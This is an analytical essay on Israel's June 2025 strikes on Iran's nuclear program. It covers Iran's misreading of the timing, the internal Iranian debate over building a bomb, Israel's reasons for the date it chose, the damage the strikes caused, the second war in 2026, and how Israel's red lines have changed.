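The best account of what Iran expected is *A miscalculation by Iran led to Israeli strikes’ extensive toll, officials say*, a New York Times article that Fassihi wrote just after the attack began. It draws on interviews with half a dozen senior officials and two members of the Revolutionary Guards, all anonymous. Fassihi reports that Iran's leaders had been planning for more than a week for an Israeli strike if the talks failed, but never expected one before the round in Oman on Sunday 15 June. They dismissed reports of an imminent attack as Israeli propaganda meant to win concessions at that meeting.

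Iran had plenty of warning. Just Security's *The Israeli Strike on Iran the U.S. Saw Coming, but Couldn’t Stop* notes that the United States had moved forces and evacuated diplomatic staff. Trump had given the talks 60 days, and by his count the deadline passed on Thursday 12 June. But anyone trying to frighten Iran before Sunday would have wanted it to see the same signs. Israel had used talk of an attack for leverage in 2011 and 2012, so Iran's leaders had some reason to suspect propaganda.

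Iran's leaders expected the United States to restrain Israel. "We expected the other side to respect this joint diplomatic effort," a foreign policy researcher in the Iranian government told The National (2025). The American ambassador to Israel had also said that Israel was unlikely to strike without Trump's approval. If Israel needed that approval, and Trump still had a meeting scheduled for Sunday, Iran could expect no attack before then. The weak point in this reasoning was the assumption that Trump would object to an attack while he was negotiating.

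Michael Doran, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American research group, says Trump and Netanyahu deliberately deceived Iran. According to Just Security's article, the American government saw the strike coming but couldn't prevent it. Either account implies that Iran expected the American schedule to protect it from attack. If Doran is right, Iran trusted a date that its enemies were using to mislead it. Otherwise, it overestimated Washington's control over Israel.

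This also helps explain why senior commanders were at home that night. They had orders to take precautions, but they didn't move to safe houses. Doran finds this extraordinary, because they had watched Israel kill the leader of Hezbollah in a bunker and the leader of Hamas in a guesthouse in Tehran. They surely knew that Israel could reach them, but by the officials' account, they didn't think it would attack that week.

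Hajizadeh and his senior staff ignored a directive against gathering in one place and held an emergency war meeting at a base in Tehran, where an Israeli strike killed them. Their decision to meet suggests they were worried, so at least part of the command may have been less complacent by then than the general account implies.

The officials who talked to Fassihi had a motive to blame the dead generals for being careless, because this drew attention away from how thoroughly Israeli intelligence had penetrated Iran. Some of them raised that too, however. Safe houses might not have saved the commanders, since Israel had already killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas.

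The surprise also left Iran much less able to hit back. Two members of the Guards said Iran had planned to fire up to 1,000 ballistic missiles at Israel. But Israel had struck the missile bases, so crews couldn't move missiles quickly from storage to the launchpads, and Iran fired only about 100 in the first waves. Iran had no bomb and had been relying on those missiles to deter an attack, so this was also a serious failure of the threshold strategy.

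### Would a bomb have prevented the attack?

Ebrahim Rezaei, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, says Iran's enemies would not have attacked a nuclear-armed Iran, according to World Israel News' *Iranian lawmaker demands path to nuclear weapons* (2026). This claim is central to the argument that the threshold strategy failed. Iran alarmed its enemies with uranium that had little civilian use, yet it had no weapon to deter them.

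Iranians who favor a bomb point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built weapons and suffered heavy sanctions, but has not been bombed since. Trump lent support to this argument in October 2026 when he said of North Korea, "When people have 11 nuclear missiles, it's nice to get along." They add that inspections did not keep Iran safe. In 2024 the IAEA carried out 682 inspections in countries without an Additional Protocol in force, and 493 of those were in Iran.

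Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, sets out this case and then rejects it in a Middle East Policy article that Tabnak summarizes. He distinguishes between nuclear technology, a usable weapon and a credible deterrent. To deter Israel or America, Iran would need weapons that could survive an attack, reliable ways to deliver them, and a protected chain of command. It would have to build all this while foreign intelligence services were watching. The political commentator Amir Ali Abolfath argues that Iran's enemies would find out before the bomb was ready, and he asks whether acquiring one "after the destruction of the country" would still deter anyone.

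Rezaei and Mousavian are answering different questions. Rezaei may well be right that Israel would have left an Iran with a working arsenal alone. But Iran would have had to build the arsenal first, and it would have been exposed to attack for months while it tried.

Iran's best time to rush to build a bomb was probably 2022 or 2023, when it had the uranium and Israel had not yet dealt with Hezbollah or finished preparing its air force. Even then, building one would have crossed the one line that successive American presidents had drawn, and the United States had the bombers to respond. The attempt seems much more likely to have ended in an attack than in a finished deterrent, though nobody can be sure that foreign spies would have noticed in time.

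Iran could also have stayed further from a bomb, as it did under the 2015 deal, when Israel didn't openly attack its nuclear sites. A supporter of the deal can fairly say that Iran's strategy failed because it got too close to building a bomb, not because it stopped short of building one. Trump's withdrawal from the deal gave Iran a good reason to want new bargaining power, but it doesn't explain why Iran needed enough enriched uranium for ten bombs.

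### The argument over building one now

In September 2025, three months after the first war, 71 of Iran's 290 members of parliament called for nuclear weapons (News, *Dozens of Iranian lawmakers call for construction of a nuclear bomb*, 2025). They argued in a letter that making and keeping a bomb for deterrence wouldn't violate Khamenei's ruling, because it is different from using one (Middle East Monitor, *Dozens of Iranian lawmakers urge nuclear weapons production*, 2025).

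Calls for a bomb have grown louder since the second war began in February 2026. In September the lawmaker Hossein Ali Haji-Deligani urged nuclear tests as soon as possible, and 130 members of parliament asked for a review of Iran's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to El Comercio's *Crecen en Irán los llamados a desarrollar el arma nuclear*. Ebrahim Rezaei wants Iran to leave the treaty and enrich to 90 percent, to be ready if a new fatwa permits weapons. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the 88 clerics who choose the supreme leader, called studying withdrawal and reviewing defense doctrine "unavoidable necessities" but did not explicitly call for a bomb, Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity* reports.

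Opponents of building a bomb inside the system tend to argue that Iran has a better deterrent. Mohammad Mokhber, an adviser to the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said in October that a country with the Strait of Hormuz "has no need for an atomic bomb", since closing it affects billions of people. Iran can also use the strait immediately, whereas it would have to survive long enough to finish a bomb. But Iran's position on the strait didn't prevent the February 2026 attack, so Mokhber can at most claim that it will deter another one.

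Foreign Minister Araghchi said in an interview published on 21 November that Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed and that Russia and China opposed changing it, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says its allies, China and Russia, oppose change in nuclear doctrine*. He also said that each side had its own arguments. A day later, General Mohammad Jafar Asadi suggested that religious rulings on making nuclear weapons could change, but stressed that he wasn't qualified to issue one, according to Shafaq News' *Iranian general*.

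Isfahani is convinced that Iran is already racing for a bomb. He cites an order in Mojtaba Khamenei's name, published on 31 October, to answer any threat with "no geographical limit". He also notes that Iran has apparently abandoned its 2,000-kilometer cap on missile range. In March Iran had fired two missiles toward the American and British base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometers away, though it denied the launch. Longer-range missiles would supply part of what Mousavian says Iran lacks, but they can also carry ordinary warheads, so they don't show that anyone has ordered a nuclear one.

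The open debate is similarly ambiguous. Officials may be preparing the public for a bomb or using the prospect of one to get better terms from Washington, as Iran has long used its enriched uranium. Mojtaba Khamenei, who would have to decide, has not appeared in public since the strike that killed his father, and he has issued no decree overturning the ban.

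## Why did the attack come in June 2025?

Israel attacked in June 2025 because an attack had become much less risky over the previous nine months, and its leaders expected the risk to rise again before the end of the year. Iran's uranium and its scientists' research were reasons to attack, but they didn't determine the timing. When Netanyahu ordered the preparations in the autumn of 2024, Iran had less than half the uranium enriched to 60 percent that it would hold on the day of the attack.

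### How an attack became less costly

Israeli planners had long expected Iran to answer an attack with missiles, and in 2024 they saw two such barrages. On 1 April an Israeli air strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus killed several senior officers. Iran replied on the night of 13 April. The Jerusalem Post counted more than 100 ballistic missiles, 170 drones and dozens of cruise missiles. On 1 October, after Israel had killed the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah, Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles. Israeli defenses, with help from the United States and other allies, stopped most of both barrages. The October missiles damaged some military bases, but only two people died.

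The Jerusalem Post reports that Netanyahu became more confident that Israel could defend itself without much American help. His air force was less sure. *The untold story of the Iran war* (Ilnai, 2025) cites officials who thought that missile defense and control of Iran's skies both required Washington's full cooperation.

Israel's retaliatory strikes in 2024 weakened Iran's air defenses. In April it hit an S-300, a long-range Russian anti-aircraft system, near the nuclear site at Isfahan. On 26 October more than 100 aircraft attacked about 20 sites, including the four remaining S-300s and several plants that made missile fuel. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel then believed it could destroy the nuclear sites "nearly at will". Iran called the damage minor to moderate. The Israeli claim looks too strong, because by Ilnai's account Iran still had dozens of missile batteries. Israel destroyed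 30 batteries on the first night of the war. Beforehand, the Israeli air force commander was prepared to lose a few planes, and some intelligence officers doubted the plan would work.

Hezbollah's defeat removed a bigger obstacle. For years the army had believed that bombing the nuclear sites would delay an Iranian bomb by only a few years and start a complex war in Lebanon. In September 2024 Israel set off explosives hidden in Hezbollah's pagers, bombed its rockets and killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah. Hardly anyone disputes that this mattered, but in late October Hezbollah was still firing at about a third of Israel hundreds of times a day. According to The Jerusalem Post, the truce of late November wasn't stable until February or March. This is much of the newspaper's explanation for why Israel didn't bomb the nuclear sites right after its October raid. Hamas also still held about 100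 hostages, and the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, were firing missiles at Israel almost daily.

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, another Iranian ally, fell in December 2024. Israel then destroyed much of what remained of the Syrian military, which let its aircraft cross the country freely. An Israeli air force general told Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues (2026), in *Killing the 'brain trust'*, that plans for attacking Iran "became very concrete" after Hezbollah's defeat and Assad's fall. Eran Lerman, a former Israeli deputy national security adviser, also credits these two events in *What Led to the Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Project?* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2025). But Israel had carried out the October raid while Assad was in power, so his fall mainly made it easier to fly to Iran day after day. Netanyahu had also ordered the preparations before Assad fell, so the fall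 can't explain that order.

American opposition weakened at the same time. In October 2024 Netanyahu doubted that Joe Biden would help defend Israel if it bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Donald Trump, who won the election in November, had called on Israel to bomb them.

### From the order to the attack

Reporters agree that Netanyahu gave the order to prepare in the autumn of 2024, but they disagree on the month. Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* places it soon after the October exchange. Ynetnews reported that Netanyahu himself dated it to November. A senior Israeli official gave The New York Times a more specific reason for the order, which Israel Hayom's *This was the moment Israel decided to strike Iran without US support* (2025) repeats. The official said that Israel had detected nuclear activity in Iran after Nasrallah's death, and that Netanyahu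 had told the military to prepare with or without the Americans.

In November, 120 intelligence and air force officials met to choose targets and listed more than 250, according to *Inside ‘Operation Narnia,’ the Daring Attack Israel Feared It Couldn’t Pull Off*, a Wall Street Journal report published by To Vima. By December, Ilnai writes, Israel's leaders were debating only when to attack. Early in Trump's second term, Netanyahu showed him four versions of the operation, ranging from Israel acting alone to the United States taking the lead.

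By March, senior Israeli officials were saying privately that they had decided to attack by June at the latest, even without American participation. One person who knew of the discussions told Shih and colleagues that Israel set this deadline because Iran would have rebuilt its air defenses by the second half of the year. This is the best evidence on the timing because it gives a reason, unrelated to uranium, for setting a date at all.

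Israel first planned to attack in late April. On the first day of the war, Netanyahu said only that various circumstances had prevented it. Lerman blames Trump's talks with Iran, and Shih and colleagues also report that the talks delayed the plan after Trump told Netanyahu about them in Washington. This explanation is more convincing than Netanyahu's, since he wanted American help in the war and had little reason to complain about Trump.

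Another plan, possibly a later version of the same one, was to attack in May. According to The New York Times article *Trump Waved Off Planned Israeli Strike on Iranian Nuclear Sites*, it aimed to set Iran's nuclear program back by a year or more, and almost every variant needed American help. According to Ynetnews' *Dramatic report*, General Michael Kurilla, who led US forces in the Middle East, was among those in favor, but Trump chose to negotiate.

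Trump gave Iran 60 days to make a deal, an ultimatum that the Washington Times (2025) dates to 12 April, the day the talks began. Klein, Ferris and colleagues report in *‘We fight or we die’* that on 26 May Netanyahu told visiting members of Congress that Israel would attack and wasn't asking for permission. Two of the members urged him to let the 60 days run out first. Two days later Trump said publicly that he had told Netanyahu to hold off (Gambrell, Miller and Madhani, 2025). Netanyahu and his military advisers made the final decision on 9 June, and Israel attacked on what Trump called "day 61".

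Trump's deadline delayed the attack more than it caused it, since Israel had wanted to strike in April. The deadline was still useful to Israel, because its leaders thought that giving diplomacy a chance would help with world opinion, and because Trump could present the attack as the result of his own warning once the deadline had passed.

Israeli leaders also had reasons to hurry. Mossad had smuggled drones and missile launchers into Iran, and the longer they stayed there, the more likely Iran was to find them. Kurilla, who had helped Israel plan, was about to retire. Iran was moving equipment deeper underground. And Israeli officials had begun to fear that Trump, who had made a separate truce with the Houthis on 6 May, might accept a nuclear deal that left Iran enriching uranium.

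The Jerusalem Post argues that the real deadline was October 2025, when the power to restore UN sanctions under the 2015 deal would lapse. This explanation is weaker because governments could use that power without anyone bombing Iran, and the UN restored the sanctions in September.

### What did Washington approve?

Officials on both sides later gave conflicting accounts of Trump's role, and some of these officials had just spent weeks misleading reporters. From late May Netanyahu's office fed Israeli journalists stories of a quarrel with Trump so that Iran would think an attack was unlikely. Ilnai's sources say that Trump was "deep in the inner circle" and took part in the deception. Mekhennet and colleagues likewise call the talks planned for 15 June a ruse.

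Klein and colleagues at CNN describe the United States as a less willing partner. They write that American officials knew the targets and the order of operations about a week ahead, although Israel limited what it shared. By late on 12 June, the officials thought they might be able to delay the attack by a few hours but not stop it. A senior official denied that Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, had been stalling the Iranians. Lerman also thinks Trump wanted a deal, and that people who see only an elaborate plot are reading too much into events.

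On the night of the attack, Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the United States was "not involved", but that November Trump claimed he had been "very much in charge" of the attack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *'I was in charge for that'*. Rubio was trying to keep Iran from attacking American troops, and Trump was claiming credit for a success, so neither statement is good evidence of the American role.

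Trump knew of the attack in advance. He had kept sharing intelligence and plans with Israel during the talks with Iran, and one person familiar with the matter described the thinking as "if talks fail, we are ready to go". He could have preferred a deal and still helped Israel hide its preparations in case he didn't get one.

### Did the stated reasons hold up?

Israel gave three main reasons for attacking: Iran's enriched uranium, secret work on a weapon, and the production of ballistic missiles.

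The claim about uranium was sound. The IAEA had measured the stock, and American officials agreed that Iran could quickly enrich it further. Estimates of how close Iran was to a bomb seemed to conflict, but mostly because they measured the time to different milestones. The estimates below come from CBS News, The News International's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme*, Mekhennet and colleagues, and Lillis and Cohen's *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (2025).

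| What Iran would have | Time needed after a decision | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | About a week | CBS News |
| Weapons-grade uranium for ten bombs | About three weeks | CBS News |
| One bomb, including the uranium for it | Three to six months | The News International |
| A crude device, untested and unsuitable for a missile | About six months | Mekhennet and colleagues |
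| A weapon it could deliver to a chosen target | Up to three years | Lillis and Cohen |

Netanyahu's estimate of "a year" or "a few months" fits the American estimates for a simple bomb. When Trump said that Iran was "weeks away" from a bomb, he was giving the time needed to produce the uranium alone. Independent experts put a launch-ready bomb months to two years away, according to Sherman (2025). But all these periods start with an Iranian decision to build a bomb, and American intelligence still held that Khamenei hadn't made that decision.

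Israel's second claim, about weapons work, was partly true. From 2023, the CIA gathered intelligence that researchers working for Iran's defense ministry were looking for a faster way to build a bomb if Khamenei allowed it. Israel reached the same view in 2024. By the following spring, its officials believed that the researchers were revisiting plastic explosives, neutron radiation and a multi-point detonation device, which sets off a nuclear explosion. American intelligence officials saw nothing startlingly new in this, and neither the CIA nor Mossad thought that Iran had started to build a bomb.

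Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* (2025) goes much further, saying that Israel had intercepted proof of "successful weaponisation experiments" and that Iran had obtained trigger components. Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu on Iran's nuclear program, was more cautious. He told Shih and colleagues that the scientists were doing suspicious research in academic settings, but that there was never a "smoking gun" showing new progress on the prohibited parts of a weapon. Nagel's account is easier to believe because he supported killing the scientists and had no reason to understate what they were doing.

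The IAEA's findings don't support the stronger claim either. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* quotes the agency's May 2025 assessment, which found "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear program. But UN News (2025) reported that Grossi also said he couldn't assure governments the program was exclusively peaceful. Inspectors could easily have missed a few scientists doing calculations at a university.

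Netanyahu's third reason was that Iran was "aiming to build a system" able to make 300 ballistic missiles a month. This is hard to reconcile with Israel's claim in October 2024 that its raid had cut Iran's output from 14 missiles a week to one and that recovery would take one to two years. An American assessment also put the recovery at a year or more. Three hundred a month is about 70 a week, five times the output before the raid. Both claims can be true if Netanyahu meant factories Iran intended to build, as his wording suggests, but then Israel didn't have to act by June. The nuclear red lines also didn't cover missiles with conventional warheads.

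### The opening strikes

Israel struck at about three in the morning on 13 June. In the first hours it killed Iran's top commanders and nine nuclear scientists, and hit air defenses, missile launchers and the enrichment site at Natanz. It killed two more senior scientists later in the war. Israeli intelligence had decided that the scientists were the "bottleneck" in making a weapon, because bombing facilities wouldn't destroy what they knew. The choice of targets suggests that Israel's concern about weaponization was real, even though Netanyahu overstated the evidence for it.

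Israel had concluded early in its planning that it couldn't destroy Fordow, and it had no firm promise that American bombers would. On 15 June the Trump administration secretly offered to lift all sanctions if Iran gave up enrichment and stopped supporting Hezbollah and Hamas. Iran refused. On 18 June Trump publicly gave Iran two more weeks. But Bob reports in *Israel's target bank in Iran expanded after US showed interest*, based on disclosures by Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, that Trump told Netanyahu that evening that he had already decided to attack. On 22 June American bombers hit Fordow and Natanz, and American cruise missiles hit Isfahan.

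If Israel's main concern had been to destroy the enrichment program, it had good reason to wait until Trump committed himself. Lerman says Israel did wait for a while, hoping the Americans would attack, then concluded that they probably wouldn't, even if the talks failed. Starting the war also made it easier for Trump to join, because Israel had already put many of Iran's air defenses and missile launchers out of action. The Wall Street Journal's reporters think Israel's early success encouraged him, and doubt that Israel could have achieved its chief aim without him.

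### Which line did Israel enforce?

Iran had crossed Netanyahu's 2012 red line, as it is usually interpreted, more than three years before the attack. It had no known stock of 90 percent enriched uranium, which Gallant had warned against, and no nuclear weapon, which was Bennett's red line. Israel's defenders can point to the "Begin Doctrine", named after the prime minister who ordered the bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Under this doctrine, Israel will stop an enemy from getting weapons of mass destruction, but it sets no limit on enrichment levels or stockpile size. The doctrine explains why Israel might attack at some point, but it would have justified an attack in 2022 just as well.

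The best argument that Iran had crossed a final threshold holds whether or not Khamenei had ordered a bomb. Iran was a week from weapons-grade uranium, and its scientists were trying to shorten the remaining steps to a bomb. By spring 2025 Israeli analysts weren't certain they would notice in time if Iran began assembling a weapon. "There is no safety zone left," an Israeli official told Shih and colleagues. Ariel Levite, a former Israeli arms control official, calls the dispute over whether Khamenei had already decided "hairsplitting", because the scientists were bringing Iran extremely close to a weapon either way.

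Iran's losses may also have made a bomb more attractive to Iran. Netanyahu said he had expected Iran to speed up its nuclear work once its allies collapsed, and Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator, was not surprised that Iran would edge back toward a bomb after such setbacks. If they are right, Israel's victory over Hezbollah made an attack on Iran more urgent as well as less risky.

But the timing fits the other reading better, that Israel attacked because it could. Shih and colleagues conclude from interviews with Israeli and American officials that new intelligence about a dash for a bomb didn't drive the decision. The Christian Science Monitor similarly stresses that Israel had long put off an attack because of the likely cost of the war, and that Iran was now temporarily vulnerable. The Jerusalem Post calls the talk of a point of no return "at least partially spin". It argues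 that a country able to track so many of Iran's scientists and generals could also see how far the program had got. (That is only partly convincing, since knowing where a scientist sleeps doesn't tell you everything he is working on.)

Israel's earlier decisions support the same conclusion. Netanyahu wanted to attack between 2010 and 2012, when Iran had no uranium enriched to 60 percent, but the expected consequences helped to stop him. In 2023 Iran had enough of it for about three bombs and Hezbollah was still intact, and Israel did not attack. The nuclear danger was greater in 2025 than in either period, which probably made Israeli leaders more willing to take risks, but the date they chose depended on Iran's air defenses.

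Danny Citrinowicz, who once headed the Iran desk in Israeli military intelligence's research department, thought Israel should have given the talks a chance. He argued that an agreement would at least have left fewer unknowns about Iran's uranium and centrifuges. The Jerusalem Post added that even a mediocre deal could have gained Israel time by reducing Iran's uranium stockpile. The case for attacking in June was therefore strongest for those who expected any deal to fail and doubted that Israel would get such a good opportunity again.

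Barak's "zone of immunity," from 2011, was the announced Israeli threshold that most closely matched the decision to attack. Katz said on 13 June that Israel was at a point where "if we miss it, we will have no way to prevent" an Iranian bomb, which is nearly what Barak had said. Katz's deadline, like Barak's, depended on how long Israel would be able to attack, so Iran couldn't have met it simply by keeping enrichment below 90 percent.

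## Did the 2025 strikes vindicate the threats?

The strikes of June 2025 proved that Israel was willing to attack Iran openly, which many people had come to doubt. They didn't prove that its red lines had worked, since Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for about ten bombs when Israel acted, and it probably still has much of it. Whether the strikes vindicated the threats depends on what the threats were meant to do, and Israeli leaders never settled on one purpose.

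### What the bombs hit

Inspectors had to assess most of the damage from satellite images. In September 2025 the IAEA reported that the attacks had destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz and badly damaged the underground halls there. At Isfahan they had damaged the plant that makes uranium gas, including the area for producing uranium metal. They had also hit three places where Iran made centrifuges or their parts.

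The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concludes that the attacks destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) quotes the institute's judgment that Iran had "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. That judgment doesn't cover any centrifuges Iran had in storage, which inspectors haven't been able to count since 2021.

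Israel left the bombing of Fordow to the United States. Three days into the war, the IAEA could see no damage there, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA chief says no further damage at Iranian enrichment facilities*. On 22 June, American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz. The next day, Rafael Grossi told the IAEA's board that craters were visible at Fordow and that nobody could yet assess the damage underground. He expected it to be "very significant" because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration. Ynetnews' *IAEA chief* reports that he said later that week that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer working.

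Grossi inferred this from the craters and from how centrifuges behave, because no inspector has been inside Fordow since 10 June 2025. The inference is sound, because centrifuges spin so fast that the bombs could break them without collapsing the halls. But it doesn't settle whether Iran could clear the halls and install new machines. The attack did at least stop a planned expansion. On 12 June, Iran had told the IAEA that it would replace the old centrifuges in six of Fordow's cascades with its advanced IR-6 model.

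### How long was the delay?

The Hill reports that Trump said the strikes had set Iran back by "decades", while Khamenei said the attackers "could not achieve anything significant". Neither claim is believable, and Iran's foreign minister soon admitted severe damage. In a leaked early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the delay at a few months. In July the Pentagon estimated it at about two years. The later estimate was based on more evidence, but it came from the department that had carried out the American strikes.

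The estimates also depend on what Iran would be trying to do. Replacing 22,000 centrifuges and the factories that made them would take years, but enriching uranium from 60 percent to weapons grade takes very little work. A hidden plant with a capacity of 1,000 separative work units a year, a fifth of that of the illustrative plant described earlier, could do this for one bomb's worth in about seven weeks. So the strikes could have set back Iran's enrichment industry by two years and its first bomb by much less.

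The most important unknown is therefore how much of the uranium survived. Diplomats think the attacks destroyed some of it, but that Iran had probably stored much of the stock in tunnels deep under Isfahan, according to Kayhan Life's *Checking Iran's enriched uranium stock is long overdue, IAEA report says*. The strikes seem to have hit only the entrances to those tunnels. If the IAEA is right that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, that site alone holds enough for nearly five bombs. Satellites have since recorded vehicles moving near the tunnels (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*), but the images can't show whether the vehicles carried uranium.

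The official American estimate of a two-year delay is shorter than the three to five years Israel had hoped to achieve by itself in 2012, even though the United States joined the 2025 strikes with its heaviest conventional bombs. In Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan*, Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's atomic energy commission for more than forty years, says he isn't certain that the military damage will bring more than "another two or three years". Waiting had a real drawback, because Iran had far more uranium and experience by 2025, so the same amount of destruction gained less time.

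Waiting also benefited Israel, because the retaliation was much weaker than its ministers had feared in 2011. Hezbollah stayed out, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead on its side. The war that followed in 2026 has killed thousands more across the region.

### Three readings of the threats

Netanyahu's defenders say that Israel always meant its threats and carried them out once it could. They argue that Israel lacked at least one of Barak's conditions for an attack (military ability, outside support and no alternatives left) in 2010, 2011, 2012 and 2021, and met them all by the spring of 2025. Netanyahu ordered the preparations within weeks of Hezbollah's collapse, as you would expect from a government that had been waiting years for a chance to attack.

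However, Israel's leaders had never publicly tied their red lines to those conditions. Iran passed Netanyahu's line without an attack, and Israel attacked while Iran was still below Gallant's. The threat of force was sincere, but anyone who used the red lines to predict its timing would have been wrong both times.

Critics think that the long wait discredited the threats and that Iran took advantage of it. The growth of Iran's stockpile supports this view. In August 2012, Iran's gas enriched to 20 percent contained about 12 kilograms of uranium-235. On the day Israel attacked, Iran's gas enriched to 20 and 60 percent contained about 301 kilograms, 24 times as much. Iran's leaders were so used to Israeli warnings that they took the June 2025 reports of a coming attack for propaganda.

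The phrase "thirteen years of unmet deadlines" exaggerates the record. Most of the warnings that gave a date were about 2012 and 2013, and the later red lines had no dates. Iran also stayed below Netanyahu's line in 2013, then kept to the 2015 deal until a year after Trump withdrew the United States from it. The critics have a much stronger case for the four years after April 2021, when Iran kept adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent and Israeli leaders kept saying that Iran must not get a bomb.

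Others think the threats were aimed mostly at Washington and that they worked. The war scare that Sobelman describes helped bring about the oil sanctions of 2012, and in June 2025 American aircraft hit Fordow with the type of bomb that Panetta had once used to reassure Barak. If only the United States could destroy Fordow, it made sense to spend years persuading Americans that Israel would go to war if they did not act.

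This reading explains 2012 better than 2025, though even the earlier scare had the unwanted effect of encouraging secret talks with Iran. In 2025, Israel brought Trump into the war by starting it and leaving him a fairly safe task to finish. That put a kind of pressure on him, but it came from an attack rather than the threat of one.

### Could Israel have attacked sooner?

The disagreement is partly about whether Israel chose to wait or had to. If it had to, it spent years threatening something it couldn't do, as the critics say. That weakness would also have given Israel a good reason to lobby Washington instead.

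By 19 June 2025, before any American strikes, the IAEA had seen signs of direct hits on underground parts of the Natanz pilot plant. Israel had also damaged Isfahan by then, but not Fordow. So Israel had been unable to destroy Fordow, the most important plant, and still was on the day it attacked. It could have hit the other two sites earlier, but waited because it expected the gains to be too small to justify the consequences. Most of the delay was therefore a choice, though Israel made it partly because of what it couldn't do at Fordow.

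### Did Israel want to deter Iran or destroy the program?

In 2012 Netanyahu told the UN that red lines prevent war. By that standard his threats failed twice, because Israel went to war with Iran in 2025 and again in 2026.

The same events look much better if the aim was to destroy the program. Iran lost its centrifuges, its senior nuclear scientists and its conversion plant. After years of unfulfilled warnings, Iran had also stopped believing them. That disbelief is no use to a government that wants its warnings obeyed, but it helped Israel carry out the attack, because Iranian commanders were sleeping at home that night.

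Netanyahu had asked for both in the same speech, but his later conduct fits the second aim better. He opposed the 2013 and 2015 agreements, which took Iran well below his red line, and he favored an attack during the 2025 talks.

### What if Israel had never made the threats?

If William Burns was right that the oil sanctions would have come anyway, Israel's threats brought them forward by perhaps a year, a modest result for a campaign that some people credit with the whole sanctions policy. The threats probably also made Iran more careful about how much 20 percent enriched uranium gas it kept.

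However, if the threats encouraged Iran to put enrichment plants underground, they helped create the target that Israel couldn't destroy. On balance, the threats of 2011 to 2013 probably led to pressure on Iran some months sooner. There is little sign that the vaguer threats after 2021 slowed Iran at all.

### The second war

In January 2026 Netanyahu told the Knesset that he and Trump shared "non-negotiable red lines". According to Shafaq News' *Israel PM*, these included blocking enrichment, removing all enriched uranium from Iran, and constant, strict oversight of its nuclear sites. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began a much larger war and killed Khamenei.

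The second war is good evidence that the threats were sincere. Israel took thirteen years to attack after setting its red line in 2012, but less than eight weeks after the demands of January 2026. However, a second war within nine months also suggests that the first had not solved the problem. Trump, who had said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the program, now said that Iran was rebuilding it. The 2025 attack also did not make Iran give way to the January demands. The war does not show whether Iran doubted the threat again or believed it and thought surrender was worse.

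The second war seems to have achieved less against the nuclear program than the first. In March the Israeli army said it had struck a plutonium production site tied to Iran's weapons program, which Iran called a water treatment facility, according to 10News' *Israel claims responsibility for strikes on Iranian nuclear-linked sites*. A plant that makes yellowcake (uranium ore concentrate) was also struck. Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes* reports that by June, after three months of war, the IAEA had made no major change to its overall assessment. Because the agency couldn't visit the sites, the unchanged assessment reflects its limited information as much as the limited change in the program.

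Israeli officials judged the result by what happened to Iran's uranium. A senior officer told The Times of Israel during the spring ceasefire that everything Israel had done in Iran would be a great failure if it did not achieve its nuclear aim, according to TRT Haber's *İsrailli askeri yetkili*. Defense Minister Israel Katz said that the two wars had destroyed the program but that the remaining material could be used to restart it, the Greek news site Liberal reports. The officer's version is more convincing, because it's difficult to call a program destroyed if it may still have enough 60 percent enriched uranium for several bombs.

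On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, under which they lifted their blockades, but it did not settle the matter. Drafts circulated earlier that month had left nuclear issues for later talks. Twelve days after the signing, Katz warned that Israel could be at war "tomorrow" and said that the army had orders to prepare its own strike plan, according to Ben Kimon's *Israel could go to war with Iran 'tomorrow,' Katz warns* (2026).

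The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July because Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, not because of the uranium, so the collapse is poor evidence that Israel was enforcing a nuclear line. The memorandum is more informative because it shows that Trump was willing to postpone Israel's main demand when he wanted oil to flow again, even though Israel had secured American bomber strikes in 2025 and an American war in 2026.

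### Red lines after the strikes

Israel's demands became stricter as its attacks succeeded. Netanyahu's 2012 line had allowed Iran to enrich to low levels, and Gallant's 2023 line had implicitly allowed enrichment to 60 percent.

| Date | Speaker | Line |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Unnamed senior Israeli official | No enrichment on Iranian soil |
| January 2026 | Netanyahu | No enrichment, and all enriched uranium out of Iran |
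| July 2026 | Security establishment, through Israel's Channel 12 | Complete removal of enriched uranium, and full freedom for Israel to attack |
| September 2026 | Unnamed Israeli source | New strikes if Iran crosses any of Israel's red lines, with or without the United States |

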